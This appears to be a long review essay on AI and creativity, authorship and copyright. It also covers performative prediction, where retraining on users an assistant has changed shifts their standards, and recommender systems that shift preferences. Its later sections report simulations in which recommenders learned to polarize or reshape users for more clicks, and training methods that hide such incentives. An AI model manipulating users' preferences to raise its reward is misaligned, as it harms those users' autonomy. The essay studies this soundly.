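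Pearson and colleagues suggest that creativity is an ability, which a person or system has if it is organized so that it can repeatedly, and not randomly, produce new and valuable things. This explains the spilled paint, because one lucky canvas is no sign of such an ability. It also explains why intention seemed so important, because if someone says what they are going to make and then makes it, the result was probably not a fluke. But a long record of good work is also evidence of the ability, and so is the capacity to adapt when somebody calls a draft dull. On this view, the aunt could correctly call the assistant creative, expressing approval of what it can do without implying that it deserves credit.

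Pearson and colleagues think philosophers may have been right when they first said that creativity requires intention, and that people's criteria may have changed since. But if people were already calling evolution creative, they may never have required intention, and philosophers may have described the category wrongly. To tell which is true, we would need to know how people classified such cases before generative AI.

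### The case for human reasons

In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) accepts that AI can produce new and valuable works, but treats "this work is creative" and "this person created it" as separate claims. For Cao, the second is true only if the person's own judgment and reasons shaped the work.

Cao adapts this idea from "meaningful human control", a standard developed for automated systems. Under this standard, a system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behavior must be traceable to people who understand what it does. Creative work complicates the first requirement, because artists often discover what they want only as they work. Cao therefore sets four conditions. The creator's reasons must be able to change during the work. She must weigh these changes herself rather than drift with the system's suggestions. Her reasons must affect what happens next. And she must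 be able to reject the direction the system tends toward and start one it did not offer.

Suppose Ruth asks for ten birthday poems for her sister and picks the one she likes best. She has made a choice, but only among the assistant's ideas. Suppose instead that one draft calls her sister "brave", and this bothers Ruth. She realizes her sister would hate a poem about her illness, so she drops the subject and tells the assistant to build the poem around the night their car broke down in Wales. The assistant still writes every line, but the poem is about Wales because of what Ruth knows and cares about. By Cao's conditions, she has a much better claim to this poem, even if it took her less time than reading the ten.

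One objection is that people invent reasons afterwards. Ruth could pick a poem at random and later explain why it was perfect. Cao replies that a reason counts only if it made a difference to how the work developed. Another objection is that many artists can't explain their choices. Cao accepts a feeling that "something is wrong here", even without an explanation at the time, if it consistently guides what the artist rejects and revises.

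These are reasonable answers, but they make authorship hard for anyone else to judge. The aunt hears only the finished poem and can't know what Ruth would have rejected. Cao also grants that the conditions are not sufficient for authorship and that nobody has yet developed a way to measure them.

The two positions are partly compatible, since Pearson and colleagues mainly ask what can be creative and Cao mainly asks who is an author. They disagree about why human intention matters. Pearson and colleagues treat it as evidence of an ability that a machine might also have. Cao argues that authorship requires a person who can defend, revise or withdraw the work, and that a machine's talent cannot make up for the absence of such a person.

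### Art without an artist

People without philosophical training also seem to separate the work from its maker. *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art?* (Mikalonytė and Kneer, 2022) analyzed answers from 511 US adults who each read about either a person or a robot making a painting. The person or robot either decided to create a piece of art or knocked over some paint while cleaning the studio. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the painting was art and that an artist had made it.

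The table shows how much higher the human's ratings were than the robot's, averaged over deliberate and accidental paintings. The unit is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Painting | "The painting is art" | "The painting was made by an artist" |
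|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.33 | 1.18 |
| Realistic landscape | 0.09 (not significant) | 1.19 |

Participants accepted the robot's painting as art almost as readily as the human's, but were far less willing to call the robot an artist. They also attributed less desire, belief and intention to the robot. Those ratings were more closely related to whether participants considered the painter an artist than to whether they considered the painting art.

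In a later study, *The Folk Concept of Art* (2023), Mikalonytė and Kneer left out robots and varied whether a person had made a work deliberately, whether it was beautiful, and whether critics and museums recognized it. The 461 people who read about paintings tended to call a painting art if it was either deliberate or beautiful, but recognition alone was not enough. They did not consider someone an artist for spilling paint, however beautiful or celebrated the result. Another 427 people who read about music were more lenient and tended to call someone an artist even for entering random notes into a computer program, if the piece sounded beautiful.

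These results count against the idea that AI has recently made people drop intention as a criterion for art, because participants who read only about human beings did not treat intention as necessary either. But both studies compare groups who read different descriptions at a single point in time, and "art" may not have the same criteria as "creative". Researchers could now give the same descriptions to new participants and see whether more of them consider the robot an artist.

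### Making AI art and judging it

Using an image generator might affect how people judge what others make with one. In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025) studied who laypeople think deserves credit and copyright for AI art. They held an online exhibition with 432 US participants and a $25 prize for each of the ten best images. They recruited 95 of the participants as creators, who each made an image with the generator DALL-E 3 and then rated it. The rest were evaluators, who each rated images by four of the creators and could see those creators' prompts and discarded attempts. The researchers randomly assigned some evaluators to make and enter an image of their own first.

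On a seven-point scale centered on 0, participants agreed slightly that the creators had used creativity (0.64) and effort (0.46), but were neutral about skill (−0.09). They also agreed slightly that the generator's users (0.51) and the artists whose work it was trained on (0.58) were authors of the images. They were neutral about whether the AI model was an author and disagreed that its developer was.

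Creators rated their own creativity 0.90 points higher than did outside evaluators, who had made nothing themselves. That could be ordinary pride. Comparing the two groups of evaluators is more informative, because both were judging other people's images. Evaluators who had made an image themselves rated the creators' creativity 0.47 points higher and their skill 0.49 points higher than outside evaluators did, even though they were competing with the creators for the prizes.

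Random assignment determined who made an image, so the experience probably caused the difference. Lima and colleagues can't say which part of it did, because everybody who used the generator also entered the competition. The ratings also don't show that people changed what they count as creative. Trying the generator may have taught them how much depends on the prompt, leading them to conclude that the creators met the usual criteria for creativity better than they would have guessed. Participants may also have had different criteria in mind, since the researchers deliberately left "creativity" undefined, and nobody rated the same images before and after using the generator.

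Evaluators who had made their own images rated the creators' authorship 0.85 points higher than the creators rated their own. Lima and colleagues suggest that creators may have wanted the benefits of authorship but not the blame if an image infringed someone's copyright. Cao describes a similar problem, in which AI users share the credit for good results but take most of the blame for harmful ones. In both cases, being considered the author also means being held responsible for the work.

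### Five artists and a percentage

The only hint of a before-and-after change comes from a small interview study. *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* (Jovanovska, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) asked five artists who owns a work made with AI, using "ownership" to include authorship. Four said it belongs to whoever had the concept, and one of them pointed out that nobody credits Michelangelo's apprentices with the Sistine Chapel. The fifth compared this view to a factory owner claiming the work of people with calloused hands.

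The artists then watched videos of ArtSplit, an imaginary program that divides ownership between artist and AI by percentage. In one video, an artist wrote a prompt and refined the image, and the program gave the artist 45 percent and the AI 55 percent. The researchers had made up the numbers to provoke a reaction. One artist, who had called AI just a tool, came to see it more as a collaborator that might own a share of the work. Another decided that the program measured contribution rather than ownership.

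Jovanovska and colleagues worried about their effect on the two artists, who had never considered whether a creative contribution could be measured. Afterwards the artists seemed to believe that it could, perhaps because scientists had shown them a program that appeared to measure one. So a demonstration can suggest a new criterion within an hour. But two people's reactions to a video don't show whether the artists still thought this way a week later, or what months of using an assistant would do.

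### A legal category that has stayed put

Copyright law has to choose among the criteria because it must decide who, if anyone, gets exclusive rights to a work. Lima and colleagues note that US law requires a small amount of creativity and does not protect a work for effort alone, while Canadian and Australian law also consider skill and effort. In the United States, the work must also have a human author.

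American courts have kept to that rule. *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026) reports that on March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. This left in place a ruling against copyright for a work without a human author, but the Court did not decide the question. The US Copyright Office takes the same position and applies it to each part of a work. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, it protected the text and the arrangement but not the AI-generated images. A person's selection and modification of AI material can count as authorship, but prompts alone do not.

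Ruth may well be the author of her poem about Wales in Cao's sense, because she redirected the whole poem for reasons of her own. But she did it entirely through prompts and changed none of the lines herself, so under the Office's approach she probably has no copyright in them.

The rule may also differ from what the public thinks. Lima's participants tended to see users as authors even though the users could not edit the images. But nobody asked comparable people the same questions ten years earlier, so we can't tell whether ordinary usage has moved away from the law or was never close to it. Many people care about the rule. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on more than 10,000 public comments, including comments from a class of middle school students.

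A fixed legal rule gives researchers something to compare ordinary usage with. Every few years, they could ask the public who the author is in the same set of cases, including some without AI, such as a ghostwritten speech. If the answers moved further from the rule while the rule stayed the same, that would show that people's judgments had changed. However, officials decide case by case how much human input is enough, so the legal category could widen in practice even if its wording stays the same.

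Other countries treat AI-generated work differently. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that India's copyright office rejected an application that named an AI system as the author, but accepted that AI-generated work can have copyright. Lima and colleagues mention a Beijing court that granted copyright to an AI-generated image.

The law may also influence how people work. According to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*, companies that use AI to write most of their software now document what their engineers contributed. Keeping these records might remind engineers that human authorship matters, or they might come to see it as just paperwork.

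### Better stories, less variety

One well-known finding about AI and creativity describes a change in the stories people write, which is easy to mistake for a change in what they count as creative. In a 2024 experiment that Cao cites, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some short-story writers ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative, and the writers who were less creative to begin with gained the most. But the stories were also more similar to one another than stories written without help.

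Both results are about the stories. The readers used whatever standard they already had, and the similarity was in the texts. The category would change if people classified the same stories differently. The stories and the category can each change without the other. A thousand writers could produce nearly identical stories while everyone still thinks a creative story must be original. Each reader might even call the story in front of them original, because they have not seen the other 999.

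Less variety could still affect the category later. People judge novelty against what they have already read, so if most stories become alike, a small departure may be enough to seem original. This might only move the cut-off for "original", as with the students who called more dots blue once blue dots became rare. Doshi and Hauser did not test this, but researchers could do so by having people rate the same older stories twice, months apart, with some of the people reading new stories that resemble one another in between.

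## What happens when an assistant is retrained on the users it has changed

Suppose the developer of Ruth's assistant collects users' ratings every few months and trains the next version on them. After a year of warm replies, Ruth rates warmth more highly than she once did, so the next version is slightly warmer. She gets used to that too, the developer collects her ratings again, and the cycle can continue without anyone having planned it.

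How directly an assistant's effect on its users feeds back into its training depends on who rates its responses. Paid raters may use assistants in their own time, so their standards can change along with other users'. AI judges trained on older human ratings may preserve older standards until the developer updates them.

### Words, theories and diagnoses that change things

Machine learning researchers call such loops "performative", a term from the philosopher J. L. Austin. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* describes a 1956 radio talk in which Austin discussed utterances that are neither true nor false because the speaker is doing something by making them. A person who says "I do" at their own wedding is getting married by saying it, rather than describing a marriage.

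The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and others applied the idea to economics. *Constructing a market, performing theory*, a history of the Chicago options exchange, argues that option pricing theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it, not because it discovered a pattern that was already there. People's use of a model can also create events that contradict it, which MacKenzie and Bamford call "counterperformativity".

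Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects that this applies Austin's term to two different relations. Saying "I promise" constitutes a promise, whereas a pricing formula changes a market only by causing people who have learned it to trade differently.

In *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking describes a "looping effect" in which experts classify people, the people change in response, and the classification no longer fits them as it did. One of Hacking's examples is multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970, at first in patients with two or three personalities. More unhappy people began to show the symptoms, therapists encouraged further personalities to appear, and within a decade the average patient had 17. Psychiatrists then came to expect this when they made the diagnosis.

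### Predictions that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning a mathematical theory of such loops. If a bank's model predicts that a customer will default, for example, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's next set of data then partly reflects its own model, though developers usually train a model as if its data came from a fixed source.

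Economists were worrying about this by 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it was about (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner 2023, a survey also called *Performative Prediction*). In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose a published forecast that a candidate will get 0 percent of the vote would produce a result above 0, and a forecast of 100 percent would produce a result below 100. If the result never jumps as the forecast varies, some forecast in between must equal the result it produces.

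Perdomo and colleagues extended this idea to models that make many predictions at once. Let θ stand for a model's settings and z for a piece of data, such as one user's rating. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on z. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data that people produce once the developer has deployed the model with settings θ. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

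PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produced. To find the optimal model, a developer has to compare each model on the data it would produce, which requires knowing how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

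In practice, developers mostly retrain. They deploy a model, collect the resulting data, and fit the next model to it:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θₜ)

A stable model is one that this procedure leaves unchanged.

### Retraining a warm assistant

As an invented example, suppose a developer can set an assistant's warmth anywhere from 0 to 100. Users who have only known a version with no warmth would like a warmth of 20. For every point of warmth the developer adds, users come to want half a point more, so

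preferred warmth = 20 + θ/2

where θ is the warmth deployed. The loss is the squared distance between the two.

The developer starts with an assistant that has a warmth of 0, finds that users want 20, and deploys a version with 20. Users then want 30. The next versions have a warmth of 30, 35 and 37.5, and the series approaches 40 because users of an assistant with a warmth of 40 want exactly 40.

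A survey at that point would find nothing to improve, because the loss is zero by current users' standard. But the assistant is 20 points warmer than users wanted at the start, which makes its loss 400 by their original standard. The first retrained version, at 20, was exactly what those earlier users had asked for, but the developer replaced it because users' ratings indicated that they wanted a warmer one.

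The one-half figure is made up, and there is no good estimate of the real one. Even the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues did not measure whether participants' ideal had changed. The relationship is also probably not linear, since the warmest AI in that trial was not the favorite.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining approaches a single stable model if

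ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can shift when the developer changes the model by one unit, which is one half in the example. The strong convexity, γ, is how sharply the loss curves upward on either side of the best model. When γ is large, the best model fits the data clearly better than similar models do. The smoothness constant, β, limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and so how strongly new data can pull the model away from its old settings.

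People must respond weakly enough to each new model that every retraining changes it less than the one before. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared distance, γ and β are both 2, so the factor in the warmth example is one half, and the distance from the stable value of 40 starts at 40 and falls to 20, 10 and 5.

If users instead wanted a full point more for each point they got, the condition would fail. The developer would deploy versions at 20, 40, 60 and 80, stopping only at the end of the scale. Retraining can also alternate forever. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0. An assistant could behave this way if users found every cold version too cold and every warm version too warm.

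We can't tell from this theorem whether retraining a real assistant would settle. Large language models have billions of settings, and their loss does not curve upward around a single best choice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that replaces some of the conditions with weaker ones by measuring changes in a model's predictions instead of its settings. But applying even a weaker theorem requires a number for how strongly users respond.

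### Why a stable model may not be the best one

In the warmth example, the stable model is also optimal, because its loss is zero. The two come apart once warmth has a cost. Suppose each unit of warmth adds 10 to the developer's loss, perhaps because warm replies are longer and more expensive to generate:

loss = (θ − preferred warmth)² + 10θ

Each time the developer retrains, it treats users' preferred warmth as fixed, so its best choice is 5 points below that level. Starting from a warmth of 0, it deploys 15, then 22.5, then 26.25, approaching 30. At 30, users prefer 35, so the developer's best choice remains 30.

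| Warmth deployed | Warmth users then want | Squared distance | Cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (optimal) | 30 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 30 (stable) | 35 | 25 | 300 | 325 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

A developer could do better by lowering warmth to the optimum of 20, because users would then want less of it. But retraining moves the assistant away from 20. Users of that version ask for 30, so the next version has a warmth of 25, and later versions drift back toward 30.

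The optimum equals what users first wanted only by coincidence. If each unit of warmth instead earned the developer 10, perhaps because attached users keep paying for subscriptions, the stable warmth would be 50 and the optimal warmth 60. So "optimal" means only that the loss is as low as possible once users have adapted, and the developer decides what the loss includes.

The model with the lowest error may not be the one whose forecasts match what happens. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose a forecast of 50 percent heads makes the coin land heads 70 percent of the time, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by a fifth of a point. The stable forecast is 75 percent, because the coin then lands heads 75 percent of the time. But the forecast with the lowest squared error is about 83 percent, at which the coin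 lands heads only about 77 percent of the time. Exaggerating the forecast reduces the error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are close together if people respond weakly enough. This guarantee can be loose. In the warmth example, it allows a gap of up to 80 points, but the actual gap is 10.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that a developer can check whether a model is stable without examining any other model. The developer collects data from the model's current users, retrains on it, and sees whether the model changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data from a stable model's users give the developer no reason to change it.

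Stability shows that a model and its users fit each other, but the outcome can still be very bad. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, discusses hospital models that predict whether a patient will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the predicted risk is high, the patient may die as a result, and the prediction will look correct in the hospital's records. In contrast, when a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon return to hospital, doctors may arrange extra care that keeps the patient well and makes the prediction false.

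A developer also sees only the people who use its assistant. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a developer trains a model on a sample, such as an app's current users, and then releases it to a larger population. In the worst case, people in the sample come to behave as the model predicts, while the wider population does the opposite. For example, current users may have grown fond of a warm assistant while everyone else is put off by it. The paper proves limits on how large the resulting errors can be, but these limits get weaker as more people change in response to the model, so the developer can learn about people less reliably from its data.

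### How far one developer can move its users

The strength of the loop depends partly on the developer's position in the market. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a measure of this in *Performative Power*. A firm's performative power is the largest average distance that a single action by the firm could move people's data from where it is now.

Suppose the assistant in the first warmth example has reached 40. If the developer raised its warmth to 100, users would come to want 70, a shift of 30 points. If the developer lowered it to 0, they would come to want 20, a shift of 20 points. The developer's performative power over preferred warmth is the larger shift, 30 points. A firm with no performative power can do no better than fit the data it already has, but a firm with a lot of it may also gain by steering people to produce data that suit it.

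Hardt and colleagues worked out what affects this power in a simple market model where people change their behavior to get a better prediction, as loan applicants might. A monopoly has the most power, especially if it can treat each person differently. Alternatives to the service reduce a firm's power, and if two firms offer perfectly interchangeable services, neither has any.

That last result is probably too optimistic for assistants. A new assistant can't fully replace one that remembers a year of Ruth's conversations. Ruth also isn't adjusting her idea of a friend to get better predictions, so she has no tradeoff to weigh and no obvious moment to switch. And if every developer sells a warm assistant, together they may change what people expect, even if each has little power alone.

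Researchers can estimate the measure without understanding the whole market, because the effect of any single action sets a lower limit on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an experiment in which consistently moving the top search result down diverted up to 66 percent of its traffic. From this and assumptions about how much of a site's traffic comes from Google, they estimate that Google could influence about 30 percent of the visits to a competing shopping service.

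The trial by Kirk and colleagues provides a rough lower limit of this kind for assistants, because participants were more inclined to seek AI companionship after using the warm AI than after using the cold one. A similar estimate for categories would require measuring how far people's criteria had moved, which is much harder than counting clicks.

### When a model and its users change together

The warmth example has a single setting and users who adjust at once. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a system that produces many kinds of output for users whose preferences change gradually. In each round, the system generates several candidates and a user picks one. The developer trains the next version on the chosen outputs and may mix in reference data, a fixed collection from outside the loop. Users' preferences then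 move a small step toward the average features of the new version's output.

The chance that a user picks a candidate is proportional to e^(τr), where r measures how well the candidate matches the user's preferences and τ measures how consistently users choose the better match. With two candidates and τ = 1, this is the formula developers use for reward models.

Small preferences compound quickly under this rule. Suppose half of an assistant's replies are warm and half are blunt, and warm replies score 0.1 higher. With τ = 5 and many candidates, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of a warm reply by e^0.5, or about 1.65. After ten rounds, warm replies outnumber blunt ones by about 148 to 1, even if users' preferences have not changed. If users also come to like warmth more, the gap in scores widens and blunt replies become rare sooner.

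Wei and colleagues proved that without reference data, any kind of output with a large enough head start takes over, and users' preferences come to match it. The result therefore depends on where the system started. With enough reference data, the system reaches the same end state from any starting point.

Another experiment used an image generator and ten classes of pictures. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became the dominant class instead. When 90 percent of the training data in each round came from an ordinary, evenly mixed collection of images, the classes stayed close to even in both cases.

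The experiment's users were all simulated, and they hardly changed. They preferred airplanes from the start and moved only 1 percent of the way toward the generator's average output in each round, so the takeover came mainly from repeated selection. At the value of τ used in the experiment, the proof about reference data applies only if chosen outputs make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data. In the experiment they made up a tenth, so the theorem doesn't explain why the system still settled.

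For an assistant, the developer could use ratings from before deployment or from a holdout group as the reference data. In the first warmth example, if half of the ratings in each round came from people who still wanted a warmth of 20, the stable warmth would be about 27 instead of 40. This would slow the loop, but someone would have to choose which ratings to keep and how much weight to give them. By keeping old ratings, the developer partly holds current users to a standard they may no longer accept.

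### More of the same thing, or a different thing

Hacking compares two conditions whose recorded rates rose sharply. The World Health Organization has defined obesity since 1998 as a body mass index above 30, and by that measure there are far more obese people than before. The recorded rate of autism also rose, from 4.5 per 10,000 children in an early British count to 57 per 10,000 in US surveys from 2006 that Hacking cites. But the definition of autism had widened in the meantime, and people disagreed about whether autism had become more common or doctors were counting more things as autism.

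Performative prediction treats every change like the rise in obesity: deploying a model can change the data, but not what each piece of data means. In the warmth example, it assumes that users who ask for 40 want more of what earlier users meant when they asked for 20. If they have only started using the numbers differently, they may want exactly what the earlier users wanted, in which case the developer has made the assistant warmer unnecessarily. If they now mean something else by "warm", such as agreeing with them, the difference between 20 and 40 does not measure anything.

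Terms from machine learning can hide this problem. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes, from concept shift, in which the relationship between a case and its outcome changes. If Ruth gives the same assistant a 2 one year and a 9 the next, that is a concept shift in their sense whatever her reason for the change, and retraining would fit the 9 in the same way.

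The model by Wei and colleagues comes closer because it lets users' priorities change. It could represent Ruth giving more weight to availability and less to honesty. But it fixes the list of features and how each output scores on them, so it could not represent Ruth adding a criterion or starting to count a polite reply as caring.

Researchers could fix some of this by treating people's criteria as part of the data. If users regularly ranked what they require of a friend, the distribution map could include how those rankings respond to each version of the assistant. But the loss would still have to score the assistant by some standard, and researchers can't tell from the theory whether to use the users' old criteria or their new ones.

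Mäki's distinction between causing and constituting helps to explain why. When a warm assistant causes its users to want more warmth, the developer must still change the assistant to satisfy them. The assistant may also have caused Ruth to stop requiring that a friend be able to need her. But it can then count as her friend without changing further, because her criteria determine what counts as one.

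The original theory also leaves out memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, people in it respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed. If the developer went back from 40 to 0, users would again want 20. Rodemann and colleagues use an extended version in which people's response depends on both the new model and their current state, which can allow for changes that don't reverse. A developer could test which version is closer to the truth by giving some users the old assistant for several months and then asking them again how warm an assistant should be and what they require of a friend.

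## What recommender systems have shown about shifting preferences

Retraining can change users' standards even when nobody benefits, but some systems do benefit when their users change. Most of the research on these concerns recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or songs a platform shows each person. Recommender systems are simpler than assistants, and researchers have been able to run experiments on real platforms.

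### How a system can gain by changing people

Platforms usually score a recommender by engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. A simple recommender shows whatever the user is most likely to click next. Some platforms, including Facebook, have also adopted reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over a series of actions. Such a system may get more reward by giving up some clicks now if that leads the user to click more later. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because people with strong preferences engage more.

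*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a small simulation of shifting preferences. A recommender offers a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance of clicking any other. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that posts from the opposing side make people more partisan, as some research on social media suggests. Right-wing posts therefore raise this user's chance of clicking later left-wing posts, up to 75 percent.

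Suppose ten right-wing posts are enough to reach the limit. In a series of 30 posts, the expected number of clicks is one from those ten and 15 from the other 20, for a total of 16. If the recommender shows only left-wing posts and the user stays the same, the expected total is 12. In a series of only 15 posts, starting with the ten right-wing posts would bring an expected 4.75 clicks, compared with 6 from showing only left-wing posts. Shifting the user's preferences therefore brings more clicks only if the series is long enough.

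The trained recommender learned a strategy of this kind. It first showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their leanings. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, and in the second half mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but didn't use the strategy on the centrist user because opposing posts had no effect on them. It learned to do this from which sequences of posts led to more clicks, without anyone telling it to polarize users.

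Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender engages in "user tampering" when it makes recommendations that it would not have learned to make if recommendations could not change people's preferences. In their simulation, tampering by polarizing users earned only about as much as a crude rule that showed random posts for the first third of the series and then stuck with the most successful source. Yet the recommender learned the polarizing strategy each time they retrained it.

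A recommender can also change people without any such detour. In a mathematical model, Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, p and q, scaled to the same length. The user's liking for the item, p·q, runs from −1 to 1. After the user consumes it, their preferences become

p + η(p·q)q

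rescaled to the original length, where η is how easily the user changes. People thus move toward what they like and away from what they dislike. Suppose η is 0.1 and a recommender keeps repeating an item that Ruth likes only slightly, at 0.2. Her liking rises to 0.47 after ten repetitions, 0.81 after 20 and 0.99 after 40.

In this model, a recommender can get nearly perfect ratings by repeating almost anything the user doesn't dislike, so a high rating is weak evidence that it found what she wanted at the start. Dean and Morgenstern also show that if the catalog is varied enough, a recommender can choose a mix of items that leaves the user's preferences roughly unchanged. But it first has to learn those preferences, and each item it shows to learn them changes them a little. The model leaves out boredom, which can work in the opposite direction. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, for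 example, people found the warm AI less engaging over time.

### Rewarding only the next click

A developer might try to remove a recommender's incentive to change its users by rewarding only immediate success. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this can fail. The paper defines an incentive as present if some behavior would raise a system's score, and as hidden if the system would not learn that behavior. A recommender that gets no feedback on the later effects of its choices should not learn that changing users raises its score.

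Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the program half a point in the current round and gains it a full point in the next. A program trained only on the current round should not cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the programs then often cooperated. Copies that had been cooperating had higher scores when they were compared, because they were benefiting from their previous move, so they were copied more often.

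The researchers also simulated a news site. Putting a topic at the top of the page always increased a reader's interest in it, and readers uninterested in the top story became less likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and usually only one type remained in the end. A recommender can become more accurate by driving away readers who are hard to predict, as well as by changing their interests.

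Krueger and colleagues built these changes into the simulation, so the result shows only that a training method can make them larger. Both methods had the same goal, so a developer can't tell from the goal alone whether a system will learn to change its users. Rotating the copies among different environments, so that each copy's investment benefited another, largely solved the problem in the game but did not work well on the news site.

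### Estimating a shift before release

Carroll and colleagues propose that developers estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. Developers first train a model to infer users' preferences, and how these develop, from records of what the users saw and chose. They then simulate the same users with the new recommender and compare the resulting preferences with the users' initial ones and with those they would have developed if the recommender had shown them random content.

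The test used simulated users whose choices became more predictable as their preferences approached certain positions. The table shows how well the content they chose suited three sets of preferences. Higher numbers mean a better fit. The "penalized" recommender also optimized for the long run, but it was rewarded for content that suited the two reference points.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences with random content |
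|---|---|---|---|
| Aims for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Aims for long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender looks best if we measure only current satisfaction, but its content was worth about nothing by the preferences its users started with. This is the same problem as Ruth's 2 and 9, but here the researchers know exactly how much the users changed. The penalty fixed most of the problem but reduced engagement by about 30 percent.

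These figures rely on the true rules by which the simulated users changed, which no developer would know. With a model learned from past data, the recommenders kept the same ranking, but the long-run recommender looked better than it was, scoring 8.91 over the three columns instead of 6.33. Random content is also a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Assistants have no obvious equivalent, since nobody would keep using one that gave random replies.

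### What happened on real platforms

All four papers used simulated users or mathematics, and the researchers decided in advance how people would change. The papers therefore show what a system may learn if people can be changed in these ways. Field experiments can measure how much people actually change.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which active US users of X were randomly assigned to one of its two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed in order of time, and the algorithmic feed showed posts chosen by X's algorithm. About a quarter of the 4,965 people in the main sample had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

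Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to about the 55th percentile. They were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to view Ukraine's president unfavorably. Their party allegiance and their hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

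Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that people who tried the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues think this may also explain an earlier finding from the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta switched Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. However, the two groups on X had chosen different feeds before the study and may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

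If the explanation is right, the X result suggests that taking an assistant away from long-time users can fail to reveal its lasting effect on them. An evaluator might find that their idea of a friend stays the same after the removal and wrongly conclude that the assistant never affected it. Comparing new users with a holdout group could detect the effect.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments on YouTube recommendations with nearly 9,000 participants. They manipulated the recommendations to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that many people blame for polarization, and found limited effects on political attitudes. Participants used a custom-built video site and, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, watched for an average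 of 23 minutes before answering the survey. This is good evidence that a single session doesn't radicalize people, but it can't show what a year of recommendations does.

### Why a real incentive may have small effects

An incentive to change users means only that the change would raise the system's score. The system may never learn how to cause the change, or the change may be too difficult. It may also have easier ways to raise its score. For example, X's algorithm showed people more entertainment, and a platform can gain a lot by matching content to people's existing tastes.

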